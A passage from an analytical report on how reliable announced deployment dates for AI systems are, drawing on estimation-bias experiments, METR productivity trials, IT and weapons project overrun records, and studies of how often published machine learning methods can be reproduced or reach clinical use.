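| A client who hopes to launch within three weeks | No comparable test | 142 hours against 214, or 34% lower |

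The second row is a fairly close comparison, because the client's figure was about a tenth of the ordinary estimate in both settings. The effect among companies was less than a third as large as in the laboratory. In the published version of the trial, Jørgensen and Grimstad stress this difference and warn against inferring the size of an effect from laboratory results. Aranda (2011), reviewing that version in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, notes that most of the effects seemed to be present but were often too weak to reach statistical significance. Jørgensen's earlier slides had called the results for the client's low figure and the three-week launch significant, and the launch result "very large". The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect more strongly than its size.

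The result for the three-week launch date is the most relevant to AI deployment dates. A rushed project should need at least as many hours of work as a relaxed one, and possibly more because extra staff have to coordinate, but the companies gave lower estimates when they knew the client was in a hurry. In *Human Biases in Forecasting of Work-Effort*, Jørgensen and Grimstad distinguish irrelevant information, which professionals mostly ignore, from relevant but misleading information, which can still have a large effect on their estimates. A launch date is the second kind, because a team can't sensibly ignore it. If a chief executive announces a date before the engineers have made their estimate, the engineers' later agreement is weak support for that date.

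Jørgensen's preferred remedy is to keep estimators from learning what the client hopes for. Someone else prepares a specification without the misleading material, and anyone who knows the desired answer takes no part in estimating. If the estimate exceeds the budget, the client should remove features rather than change the estimate.

The estimates also varied far more between companies than the launch date could explain. For the project with the three-week launch, they ranged from 17 to 1,160 hours. Even within the middle half of the estimates, the highest was 2.6 times the lowest. A buyer who asks only one company therefore gets an estimate that reflects the company more than the project.

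Because the researchers assigned the specifications at random, they can conclude that the hoped-for date caused the lower estimates. They can't tell which estimates were right, since no company in the trial built the systems. These experiments also can't show how large the error would be in a project that lasts several years and employs hundreds of people. Each thesis student was finishing a single piece of work within a few months. A large project has reviewers who may catch optimistic estimates, but it also has parts that depend on one another and managers who need funding, so the error could be smaller or much larger than the students' 1.6.

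### Developers' forecasts of help from AI

A schedule for a new AI system may assume that AI tools will speed up the work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested that assumption in a 2025 trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for about five years on average. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI tools.

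Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and still believed afterward that it had saved them about 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%. If a manager had used the developers' forecast to plan work that would take 100 hours without AI, the plan would have allowed 76 hours and the work would have taken 119. This mistake alone would have produced a schedule ratio of almost 1.6.

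Sixteen people is a small sample, and the plausible range for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The developers also knew their code extremely well, so an assistant could add less than it might for a newcomer. Still, doing the work did not correct their belief. People who use a tool rarely see how long the same task would have taken without it, so they may learn little from experience about its effect on their speed unless somebody measures it.

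The slowdown found in METR's first trial is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both plausible ranges extend to 9% more time, so neither result rules out a small slowdown. But the trial probably understated the benefit, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and AI may well have helped most on those tasks. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and decided it needed a different way to measure the gain.

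The models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than the ones in either trial, so planners should not now assume a 19% slowdown. The first group's forecast of a 24% saving was wrong for the tools they had, but it is close to the saving estimated a year later for the returning developers, who used newer tools.

### Judging an idea before anyone has tried it

A date for an unbuilt system also assumes that the design will work, which people have to judge from a description. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of an editor who finds a manuscript more impressive than 95% of similar books and predicts sales in the top 5%. The prediction matches the impression but ignores how poorly impressions predict sales. The editor should move the prediction toward the average for such books, and move it further when impressions are a weaker guide to sales. Smith and Winkler also advise moving project estimates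 toward an average.

The same correction applies to a design. Suppose reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.3 with how well designs eventually perform, and both follow a bell curve. A design at the 95th percentile of scores is 1.64 standard deviations above average, but its expected performance is only 0.3 × 1.64 = 0.49 standard deviations above average, or about the 69th percentile. The 0.3 is invented, and nobody knows the true correlation for most kinds of design.

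In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang compared specialists' judgements of research ideas before and after the ideas were carried out. In an earlier experiment, specialists in language technology had rated research proposals written by other specialists or by an AI model, and had judged the AI's ideas more novel. The team then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one a proposal to carry out. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the work and wrote a four-page paper about the results. Other specialists reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

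Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure: novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's ideas lost the lead they had held as proposals, and the human ideas now scored higher on many measures. Reviewers of a finished paper could see whether the method had beaten existing ones and how sound the experiments were, which a proposal cannot show.

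Random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI's ideas went to weaker researchers. But the result depends on the model that produced the ideas, and newer models may propose better ones. All the projects were small enough for one person to carry out, and the reviewers graded quality rather than whether the work finished on time, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how late a system will be. It is still a reason to doubt a date that depends on experts liking the design, because these experts changed their ranking of the two groups of ideas after only about 100 hours of work on each idea.

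## Schedule records of software and weapons projects

Records of real projects can show how late large systems run, which experiments on small tasks can't. One large set of records covers ordinary IT systems, which seldom depend on new inventions, and another covers American weapons, some of which began with technology that existed only in studies. The weapons records allow a rough test of whether a date is less reliable when the design is unproven.

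### The typical IT project and the worst ones

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, collected records of 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014 and cost $56.5 billion in all. About half the records came from companies and half from US federal agencies, which released theirs under freedom of information law. Many of the projects set up systems for managing staff, supply chains or company-wide planning. The researchers had both the budget and the final cost for 4,677 projects.

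The median project came in on budget, and projects came in under budget about as often as over it. But the mean cost was 1.8 times the budget, because a few projects went far over. The worst was a small job to customise workflow software, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. That job accounts for about 7% of the average overrun across all 4,677 projects. Cost overruns did not change noticeably over the 13 years.

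The researchers describe the large overruns with a power law, a curve that falls so slowly that extreme values stay fairly common. If x is a project's actual cost divided by its budget, the density of projects at x is

f(x) = ((a − 1)/x0)(x/x0)^(−a), for x greater than x0.

Here x0 is where the tail begins, and a sets how quickly it thins out, so a lower a means a fatter tail. The share of tail projects above any value x is (x/x0)^(−(a − 1)). For cost, the best fit was a = 2.3 and x0 = 2.0, so the curve describes projects that cost more than twice their budget.

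The researchers report this tail as 495 projects and as 26.5% of observations, but 495 is only 10.6% of the 4,677 projects. The 26.5% is probably a share of the projects that went over budget at all, which would number about 1,868. So roughly one IT project in ten cost more than twice its budget, rather than one in four.

For schedules there were 962 usable records. The fit was a = 3.3 and x0 = 1.08, where x is now the schedule ratio, so this tail contains every project that ran more than 8% over its planned time. The formula gives these shares:

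| Multiple of the plan | Projects above it, among those over twice their budget | Projects above it, among those over 8% late |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 24% |
| 3 | 59% | 10% |
| 5 | 30% | 3% |
| 10 | 12% | 0.6% |

By the same formula, half of the late projects took more than 1.46 times as long as planned, and the mean was 1.91 times as long. These figures exclude projects that finished on time or nearly on time, so they can't be read as the odds for a new project.

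Delays were much less extreme than cost overruns. For cost, the exponent a is below 3, which makes the variance infinite, so in practice the spread keeps growing as researchers add projects. For schedules, a is 3.3 and the variance is finite, so the spread stabilizes in a large enough sample. One likely reason for the difference is that a company in trouble can hire more people, which raises the cost faster than it moves the date.

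### Why the averages disagree

Flyvbjerg and colleagues review a study by Little of 106 software projects at one company. On average the projects took twice as long as the company had first estimated, and the worst overrun was close to 700%. Other studies in the review found far smaller delays.

| Projects | Where the figures came from | Average schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|
| 106 at one software company | Project data | 100% |
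| 89 in-house applications at 89 firms | Survey of IT directors | 23% |
| 72 systems at 23 organisations | Interviews with managers | 22% |
| 42 software projects | Interviews with managers | 10% with flexible methods, 15% with step-by-step methods |

The results differ partly because the studies measured from different starting points. Little measured from the original estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues measured from the final business case, which an organisation approves after negotiating the budget and settling what it is buying. By then it has usually discarded the most hopeful early figures. A developer's announced date for an unbuilt AI system resembles an original estimate, so Little's figure is probably the closer guide, even though it comes from a single company.

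Interviews and surveys can understate delays. A manager choosing a project to discuss in an interview may not pick the worst one, and a survey that asks for a rating from one to five can't record that a project took six times as long as planned. Flyvbjerg and colleagues avoided both problems by using written records, but only 29 of the 367 firms they approached agreed to take part. They suspect that firms willing to share their records run better projects than the others.

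Small samples also tend to miss the rare extreme delays that raise an average. If schedule ratios follow the fitted power law, the expected largest ratio among n projects grows roughly as n^0.43. The largest ratio among 962 projects should be about four times the largest among 42.

Finally, some of the averages measure cost overruns and others measure delays. In the study of 72 systems, costs overran by 67% on average and schedules by 22%, so using the cost figure as evidence about dates would make the average delay look about three times as long as it was.

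### Two curves for the same delays

Little concluded that his projects followed a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve that researchers have also fitted to construction delays. Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested that curve against their cost data and found that the power law fitted clearly better. They also report the power law as the best fit for schedules, but the evidence is weaker because they had only 962 records and their test showed only that they could not reject it.

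The choice of curve makes little difference to the odds of a moderate delay. Suppose Little's projects had a sigma of 0.5, as in the earlier example of a 24-month project. With a mean ratio of 2, the median would be about 1.8. Around 24% of projects would take more than 2.5 times as long as planned, 1.9% more than 5 times, and 0.03% more than 10 times. The first doubling of the ratio, from 2.5 to 5, cuts the share by a factor of 13, and the second cuts it by a factor of about 70. Under the power law for schedules, every doubling cuts the share by a factor of 4.9.

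Either curve is adequate for estimating whether a system will be a year late, but the two give very different odds that a three-year project will take 30 years. It is hard to tell from the records which odds are right, because even if all 962 projects had been late, the power law would predict only about six that took more than ten times as long as planned.

### How one fault might spread

When teams work in parallel, one late part delays the final assembly. Flyvbjerg and colleagues propose that IT systems have a worse problem, because a fault in one component forces changes in the components connected to it, and then in the components connected to those. They compare this to a forest fire, where the damage from one lightning strike depends on how many trees stand close together.

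They tested the idea on 5,000 simulated projects, each with 300 components planned to cost one unit apiece. In each project, 148 components had no connections and most of the others had between one and five, but one had 25 and another had 75. The simulation gave a randomly chosen component an overrun of up to 280 units and passed the same overrun along each of its connections. An overrun of 280 units in an isolated component leaves the project at less than twice its planned cost, while the same overrun in the component with 75 connections raises the total to more than 70 times the plan.

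The simulated overruns fitted a power law with a = 2.5, close to the 2.3 in the real data. But the fit applied only to projects that cost more than about 29 times their plan, while the real tail begins at twice the budget. The researchers had also built the highly connected components into the model and taken the maximum of 280 from their own records. So the simulation shows that faults that spread could produce a fat tail, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested the mechanism on real projects. They also suggest that managers may have little power to contain overruns, because the simulation included no managers and still resembled the data. That conclusion seems premature, because the simulated overruns were so much larger than the real ones.

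The idea still helps in reading an architecture document. A new memory component that every other part has to use is more likely to delay deployment than an equally difficult new component that few other parts depend on.

### The projects that are missing

Flyvbjerg and colleagues had no cancelled projects in their data, because organisations seldom record how such projects ended. This is the most serious limit on the finding that the median project was on budget. Suppose an organisation starts 100 projects, finishes 60 on time and 20 late, and cancels the other 20. A database of its finished projects will show that 75% were on time, but only 60% of the projects it started were.

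The data also leave out projects that were still running when the researchers collected it. Companies supplied projects that had finished within the previous five years, so a project still unfinished after ten years would not appear. Both gaps make the record look better than what the people waiting for the projects experienced.

The figures therefore describe projects that an organisation had approved, funded and completed, mostly for familiar purposes. They give no direct evidence about designs that nobody has shown to work. The best records of such designs come from weapons programmes.

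### Weapons that began with untested technology

GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999) examined 23 technologies, 19 from five weapons programmes and four from commercial products. The auditors asked each technology's managers what readiness level it had reached when it entered product development. The answers ranged from level 2 to level 9.

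Products whose key technologies were at technology readiness levels 6 to 8 when their programmes began had met their cost and schedule targets or were on course to do so. Military programmes that accepted technologies at level 5 or below had significant delays and cost increases. The programme with the least mature technologies was the Brilliant Anti-Armor Submunition, a weapon meant to find tanks by their sound. The Army began the programme with one key technology at level 2 and four at level 3, and did not build a prototype of the sound sensor until more than six years later. By December 1998, the programme's schedule had slipped 62% and its cost had grown 88%.

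The Comanche helicopter did worse. Its schedule slipped by 120% and its costs grew by 101%, but GAO warns that changes to the programme's funding and scope were also to blame. Comparing parts within the programme is more informative, because they all shared the same funding and managers. The engine and rotor began at level 5 and caused relatively little trouble. The night-vision sensor and integrated electronics began at level 3, and neither had got past level 5 about ten years after the programme's launch.

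The successful products had also spent years in development before anyone set a date for them. Ford began developing voice controls for cars by 1983, started linking them to a specific vehicle in 1993, and included them in the design of a new Jaguar in 1995, when they were at technology readiness level 8. They appeared on the 1999 model. Ford told GAO that the product met every time target set when product development began, but about 12 of the 16 years had already passed by then. To announce a launch date in 1983, Ford would have had to forecast all 16 years.

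Ford and the other successful teams were also willing to drop a technology. Ford's Jaguar team rejected a night-vision system that had reached level 8 because it cost too much. The Navy dropped a new weapon-ejection system for its submarines when the technology failed to mature, and used an existing one instead. Both decisions protected the product's delivery date, but the product went without the new technology.

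GAO's sample was small and not random. GAO chose the commercial firms because they were known for developing products quickly, and it reports final schedule results for only four products, two with mature technologies and two without. The managers also rated their technologies after they knew how the projects had gone.

In 1999 the Marine Corps' Advanced Amphibious Assault Vehicle was within 15% of its cost and schedule estimates, and GAO cited it as an example of good practice. The Marines later renamed it the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle and in 2003 planned to have it in service by September 2008. The programme underwent a major restructuring in 2007 and was cancelled in 2011.

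### Fast-track programmes in 2026

The US Defense Department now has a faster route for some weapons, meant to take no more than five years. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. Nine programmes that began with several immature technologies had made limited progress in maturing them. Seven of the eight programmes that GAO checked while they were still on the route had technologies that needed further development. Some programmes it reviewed were ending without producing anything that soldiers could use.

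A five-year limit evidently does not make a technology mature in that time. However, these figures cover only the programmes that began with immature technology, and a fair test would also need results from the other 22. Major weapons programmes outside the fast route are also slow, now taking more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability.

### Programmes that were called mature and still ran late

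McKeon (2012), in *Review and Analysis of GAO Reports on Major Weapon Systems*, followed eight large programmes through GAO's annual reports from 2003 to 2011. Six of the eight eventually reported all their critical technologies as mature. McKeon found that those programmes had significant delays and cost overruns afterwards, and concluded that readiness levels are not a good indicator of how a programme will perform.

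The Army's program for Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, reported all three of its critical technologies mature in 2006, and its schedule then grew by 35 months within four years. The cost per shell, including research, more than tripled. The amphibious vehicle program reported full maturity in 2005, and its cost per vehicle had more than doubled by the time it was cancelled.

But the evidence is weaker than the count of six out of eight suggests. Two of the six, the Reaper and Global Hawk drones, had almost no growth in cost per aircraft after their technologies matured, though the Reaper benefited from a larger order. McKeon also tracked maturity year by year only from 2004, long after most of the programmes had started. Excalibur, for example, began in 1997 and still had no mature technologies in 2005, which is the situation GAO warns about, so it is poor evidence that starting with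 mature technology fails to help.

The remaining cases show that a readiness rating can leave out a part that delays the system. An upgrade of the C-5 transport aircraft had only one critical technology, a commercial engine already on the market, so the programme was rated fully mature throughout. In 2004, programme officials said the greatest risk was in developing and integrating the software. SBIRS, a missile-warning satellite system, reported all three of its critical technologies mature in 2004, but its flight software failed unexpectedly in a 2007 test. The Defense Department expected the redesign to delay the first launch by at least 15 months and cost about $414 million.

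This applies to AI systems made from proven models. A language model, a search tool and a database that work well separately may each deserve a high rating even if the system that combines them has never run.

### When more mature programmes seem to cost more

In *A Mixed-Method Analysis of Schedule and Cost Growth in Defense Acquisition Programs*, Hans, Chaudhari and colleagues (2021) compiled GAO data on 19 weapons programmes from 2003 to 2017. Among the 17 programmes with the necessary data, those that started development with more mature technologies later had larger increases in total cost. If there were no relationship, a pattern that strong would arise by chance about once in 2,000 times.

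Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the way the researchers measured cost may account for much of the result. Total cost depends on how many weapons the government buys, and they describe no adjustment for changes in the number ordered. The table below lists their cost and quantity figures for five programmes, along with each programme's reported maturity. The last column shows total cost divided by the number of units.

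| Programme | Critical technologies | Units planned, first and last report | Change in total cost | Change in cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHA 6 assault ship | Mature at the start | 1, then 3 | +190% | −3% |
| AEHF communications satellites | All 14 mature | 5, then 6 | +106% | +72% |
| SBIRS satellites | All 3 mature in 2004 | 5, then 6 | +297% | +231% |
| DD(X) destroyer | 1 of 12 mature in 2006 | 32, then 3 | −37% | +568% |
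| Excalibur shell | None of 3 mature in 2004 | 76,677, then 7,474 | −62% | +292% |

The assault ship programme was mature but appears to have had a huge overrun because the Navy ordered two more ships. The destroyer programme was immature but appears to have saved money because the Navy cut 29 of its 32 ships. Cost per unit is also an imperfect measure, since a small order spreads the whole cost of research over few units, which exaggerates the trouble with the destroyer and the shell. The satellites fit GAO's theory poorly on either measure, because they had mature technologies and still became far more expensive.

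Hans and colleagues found that satellite programmes tended to begin with the most mature technologies but also had the largest cost increases. The difficulty of building satellites probably explains this. Engineers can't fully test a satellite before launch, so faults appear late, when changes cost most. Comparing a satellite with a radio therefore mixes the effect of maturity with the effect of difficulty. It would be fairer to compare satellite programmes that began with mature technologies with those that began with immature ones, but a sample of 19 programmes has too few of either.

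The statistical test also concerned cost rather than dates, but the same dataset gives an early and a late figure for the acquisition time of 15 programmes, measured from the start to a first usable capability. The ratio of the late figure to the early one had a median of 1.43 and a mean of 1.55, and ranged from 0.98, for a small bomb that finished a month early, to 2.33. The true schedule ratios may well be higher, because some of the late figures were still forecasts and the early ones date from each programme's first appearance in the data.

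Acquisition time more than doubled for the DD(X) destroyer, the Global Hawk drone and two military radios. Early technology maturity is known for three of these four programmes, and it was low. The destroyer had 1 mature technology out of 12, Global Hawk had 4 out of 14 in 2004, and the ground radio had none out of 20. Acquisition time grew less for two programmes with mature technologies, by 53% for the AEHF satellites and 21% for the assault ship. The F-35 fighter is a partial exception to this pattern. None of its eight critical technologies was mature in 2004, yet its acquisition time grew by only 35%. That still added more than five years to a planned 175 months.

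The schedules of these few programmes tend to support GAO's original view, though there are too few to settle the matter. The written explanations that Hans and colleagues collected from GAO's reports also support it. They cite immature technology more often in the first half of a programme and testing problems more often in the second. But they are not fully independent evidence, because GAO had been telling the Pentagon since 1999 that immature technology causes delay, and its auditors may have been quick to recognise the cause they expected.

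### Who decides that a technology is mature

These studies may also disagree because of how technologies were rated. In the 1999 study, managers could have given failed technologies low scores in hindsight, which would make the link between readiness and punctuality look too strong. In the later annual reports, much of the information came from programme offices that were still competing for money and so had a reason to call a technology mature early. If some did, late programmes would be counted among the mature ones, and the link would look too weak.

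McKeon found clear signs of unreliable reporting in a related measure, the share of engineering drawings that a programme had finished. The C-5 upgrade reported 98% for three years, then 90%, 80%, 90% and 100%. Excalibur spent an estimated $257 million on research and development between 2007 and 2010, after reporting that all its drawings were done. Maturity ratings could also fall. The ground radio programme reported 19 of its 20 technologies mature in 2009 and only 12 a year later. Engineers may have discovered new problems, or the earlier figure may have been wrong, but either way the 2009 figure would have misled a buyer who relied on it.

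Independent review is the obvious remedy, and US law requires an independent review of the technology before a major weapons programme enters full development. In its 2020 guide, GAO distinguishes assessments a team makes for its own use from those that support a decision to commit large sums. It acknowledges that engineers, scientists and programme managers judge readiness differently, and that some agencies have questioned whether the assessments are worth doing.

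Few AI developers publish ratings of this kind. An outsider usually has only the developer's description of what works, and should treat it as a self-assessment by someone who is raising money.

### Final dates that stay still while the work slips

A programme's published end date may be the last date to change. McKeon found that some programmes delayed the start of production but kept the same completion date, which suggests that managers planned to make up the lost time. Excalibur's planned date for entering service stayed at September 2008 until 2008 itself, then slipped by more than two years over the next few years. In 2026, GAO found that several major programmes were delaying intermediate steps without changing their delivery dates. It expects the 12-year average to rise as a result.

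The estimated total cost of research for the amphibious vehicle rose each year by about as much as the programme had spent that year, so the remaining work never seemed to shrink. An AI developer that reports steady progress but has the same amount left to do each year is in a similar position, whatever its official date.

### How far the records reach

The weapons records suggest that immature technology is stronger evidence of delay than mature technology is of punctuality, because software, integration and testing can still go wrong when the technology is mature. A forecaster who learns that a design is unproven should therefore move the expected date later, by more than they would move it earlier on learning that every component works.

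The size of the adjustment is much harder to estimate. An architecture document belongs at level 1 or 2, and only one of GAO's 23 technologies, the submunition's sound sensor, started that low, at level 2. The sensor's programme also had army funding, a waiting customer and years to build the first prototype. Its 62% slip is a single case from a favourable setting, and most AI designs that exist only on paper have none of those advantages.

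## How many published AI designs become working systems

Weapons records contain too few unproven designs to give a base rate, but published AI research contains thousands. Researchers have counted how many of these designs could be rebuilt by other people, how many still gave an improvement when rebuilt, and how many reached users. Nobody seems to have followed one set of designs through all three steps, so a forecaster has to estimate the success rate at each step from a different set.

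Most published designs are also further along than an architecture document. A machine learning paper normally reports experiments, so its method has worked at least once, for its authors. A design that nobody has run lacks that evidence, and its odds of becoming a working system are probably worse than the ones below.

### Rebuilding a method from its description

Between 2012 and 2017, the researcher Edward Raff tried to implement the methods in 255 machine learning papers without looking at the original code. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports that he succeeded with 162 of them, or 63.5%. A paper generally counted as a success if Raff's own code confirmed at least three quarters of its claims. The standard was looser for speed, so a method described as 700 times faster than its rivals would pass if it proved 300 times faster.

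As far as Raff could recall afterwards, the usual problem with a paper was that its description left something out, such as a step of the algorithm or a setting that looked minor but made a big difference. Raff rarely suspected that the results were false. An architecture document can also omit such details, and its readers can't find the gaps until they try to build from it.

Designers can sometimes fill the gaps in their papers. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) points out that authors who knew their results would hold up may have been more willing to help, so the replies probably explain only part of the difference. Raff reproduced 139 of the other 205 papers (68%) without contacting their authors.

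The 63.5% figure comes from one person's choice of papers. Many of the attempts were for a software library that Raff was writing, and some concerned well-known algorithms that lecture notes already explained. The methods were also small by today's standards. Raff rated an algorithm as highly difficult if it took more than 1,500 lines of code, and never managed to reproduce a paper that needed a computing cluster, despite having access to one. The figure is therefore a fair guide to whether a competent programmer can rebuild a modest published method, but a poor guide to whether anyone can rebuild a large AI system.

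For *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020), Raff recovered start and end dates for 90 of the 162 successes, which took a median of 53.5 days and a mean of 218.8. The longest effort in the original study took four and a half years. These calendar times overstate the labour involved because Raff was also doing other work. The times are extremely skewed, and if they follow a lognormal curve, a mean four times the median implies a sigma of about 1.7, compared with 0.5 in the earlier example of a 24-month project. About one attempt in twelve would then take more than ten times the median.

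Because of that skew, the success rate depends on when someone counts. With a limit of eight weeks each, almost half of the 90 attempts would have counted as failures. Raff's second paper therefore treats the 93 failed attempts as unfinished, because they might have succeeded with more effort, though nobody knows how many would have.

Having the authors' code does not guarantee success either. *CORE-Bench* (2024) reviews a 2022 challenge in which researchers tried to reproduce one another's papers. When both code and data were available, they fully reproduced 18 of 28 papers (64%) and partly reproduced the other 10. That rate is almost the same as Raff's, though the challenge's test was stricter because all the main claims had to hold.

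### What AI agents can build from a paper

AI agents now do much of this work, which could shorten the path from a design to a first implementation. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an early test by OpenAI researchers, tested whether agents could replicate 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference without the authors' code. The papers' authors helped write the marking schemes, which break the work into 8,316 requirements. The best agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned 21.0% of the marks on average. This is a share of weighted requirements, so it doesn't mean that the agent replicated one paper in five.

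Writing the code was easier than reproducing the results. OpenAI's o1 model scored 43.4% when graded only on its code, but 24.4% when the code also had to run and produce the paper's results. Agents also stopped too soon. Their programs ran for five and a half minutes on average, although the researchers allowed 12 hours for each finished replication to run.

People did better than o1 when they had enough time. On three of the papers, o1 earned 26.6% of the marks, most of them within the first hour. People who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning started more slowly, overtook o1 after about a day, and earned 41.4% after 48 hours of work. The researchers counted only the best of three human attempts at each paper, which somewhat inflates the human score.

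These scores are for models from early 2025 and are well out of date. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* page lists a score of 63.5% for Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The page doesn't specify whether this is for the full test or the version that marks only code, a choice that made a large difference to o1's score. Developers have also begun to train agents for this kind of task. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes an agent trained on 310 tasks that involved recreating figures from published papers.

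A newer test, described in *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), uses the simpler criterion of whether the agent obtained the paper's main result. The researchers chose one central result from each of 100 papers presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, in the cheapest version that supported the paper's claim, and grouped the papers by what their authors had released.

| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Best agent's success rate | Share of papers of this kind |
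|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run it | 41% | 33% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 27% | 44% |
| No code, though the data were public | Write the method from the paper | 15% | 13% |

The last column comes from 687 papers that the researchers classified before choosing the 100. The remaining 10% reported no experiments or depended on material that outsiders couldn't get.

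The third row is the closest to building from an architecture document, and the four agents together succeeded in 13 of its 132 attempts. Their most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Lack of computing power seldom caused failure, since unsuccessful attempts used 29% of their allowance on average. But the agents did badly on papers in the highest computing band, as Raff had on the most demanding papers, and succeeded in one of 48 attempts.

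The rates almost certainly understate what the best agents can do, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. They also note that recent models have nearly solved CORE-Bench, in which agents rerun code that is known to work. They had no human attempts for comparison. In 76 of the 400 runs, the agent carried out the method faithfully but got a number outside the permitted range, which could be due to the agent, the paper or random variation.

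Each attempt cost about $12, though, and each confirmed success cost $66 on average, so even a low success rate can be worth paying for. A team can now find out much sooner than Raff could whether a published method works, provided it can recognise a success. The agents couldn't reliably tell when they had succeeded. One claimed 43 successes when the graders confirmed 10, and another claimed 19 when they confirmed 27.

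Checking is even harder when a design has never been built. The agents in these tests could tell whether they had matched a published number, but the first people to build a new architecture have no such number. If their system performs poorly, they have to work out whether a bug or the design itself is the cause.

### What a failed attempt shows

A reproduction can fail even when the design is sound, for example because the data are private or the code takes very long to run. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, had an AI agent check 133 tables and figures from 36 accepted papers, using the papers' own code. Only 48 checks succeeded, but in 68 of the 85 that did not, the auditors saw no reason to ask the papers' authors for anything. The auditors raised 20 problems and closed them all after the authors explained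 or repaired something, although some results remained unverified.

A much larger exercise in the summer of 2026 had the same difficulty. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, invited people to use coding agents to reproduce papers accepted by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* gives the results for 2,226 papers. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of them and every claim it examined in 266, or 12%. At least one claim was false or disputed in 23%.

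The gap between the 12% and Raff's 63.5% shouldn't be read as a decline, because Raff sometimes spent months on a paper, while the ICML challenge lasted 19 days. Hugging Face offered early participants $20 of computing credit each, according to its *Reproducing ICML 2026* page. Many claims stayed undecided because the tests were too small or needed materials were missing. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Dong and colleagues recount that the organisers withdrew one finding against a paper after discovering that the attempt had compared running times in different units.

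It helps forecasters to distinguish designs that failed from designs that nobody tested properly. A low success rate after 19 days is good evidence that the work usually takes longer than 19 days, but much weaker evidence that it can't be done.

### Whether the improvement survives

A team can rebuild a method correctly and find that it works no better than the one the team already had. This matters for stated deployment dates because a developer who announces a new architecture usually promises that it will do something existing systems can't.

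In his second paper, Raff describes a 2019 study by Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach of 18 papers on neural networks that recommend products or films. They could reproduce seven with reasonable effort. Six of those seven performed worse than older, simpler methods that had been properly tuned. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned method without a neural network.

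Narang and colleagues at Google asked a similar question about the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). Other researchers had published many changes to the Transformer, each with experiments that showed a gain. The Google team put many of these changes into one codebase and tested them on the same tasks. Most made no meaningful difference. Most of the changes that did help were either small or had been developed in that same codebase. The team suspected that many gains depended on details of the original implementation.

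Some of the changes have since become standard in large language models, including gated activation functions and a simpler way of normalising the numbers inside the network. Both helped in Google's tests. Unlike a wholly new architecture, they are easy to add to a working system and easy to remove if they don't help.

A later Google study, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay and colleagues, 2022), compared ten architectures at several sizes and found that the best one at one size was not always the best at another. A developer with a promising small prototype therefore still has to show that its advantage holds in the full-size system, and the largest training runs are too expensive to repeat often.

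Published gains probably shrink because researchers try many variants and publish the one that scored best, and part of that score is luck. The earliest of several estimated dates tends to slip for the same reason. Researchers also have more reason to tune their own method than the one they are trying to beat. The specialists who changed their ranking of research ideas after seeing the ideas carried out were correcting a related mistake at an earlier stage.

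The ICML exercise shows that such problems persist. The confirmed errors Abid lists include a paper whose code optimised something different from what its theory described, and an evaluation distorted by padding, the filler that makes texts equal in length. These are single cases, so they don't show how often a new architecture fails to help in 2026, and the older studies are too narrow to supply that rate. A forecaster can reasonably treat a gain as unproven when only the design's inventors have measured it, and give it much more weight once an independent team has measured it using different code.

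### From prototype to hospital ward

Intensive care has some of the best counts of how far AI research gets toward working systems. Its wards record a great deal of data, which researchers have used to build models that predict which patients will deteriorate or die. In *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,263 studies from July 2020 to June 2024 and assigned each a technology readiness level (TRL) on a scale adapted for hospitals.

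| TRL | What the study had done | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or below | Developed a model or prototype | 936 | 74% |
| 5 | Tested the model in a setting not used to develop it | 302 | 24% |
| 6 | Ran it live without showing staff the results | 5 | 0.4% |
| 7 | Tested whether it could fit into the ward's work | 5 | 0.4% |
| 8 | Tested whether it was effective in the clinic | 15 | 1.2% |
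| 9 | Made it part of routine care | 0 | 0% |

Berkhout and colleagues classified studies and did not follow individual models from one level to the next, so their counts don't show that an intensive care model has a 2% chance of reaching patients or that it has no chance of routine use.

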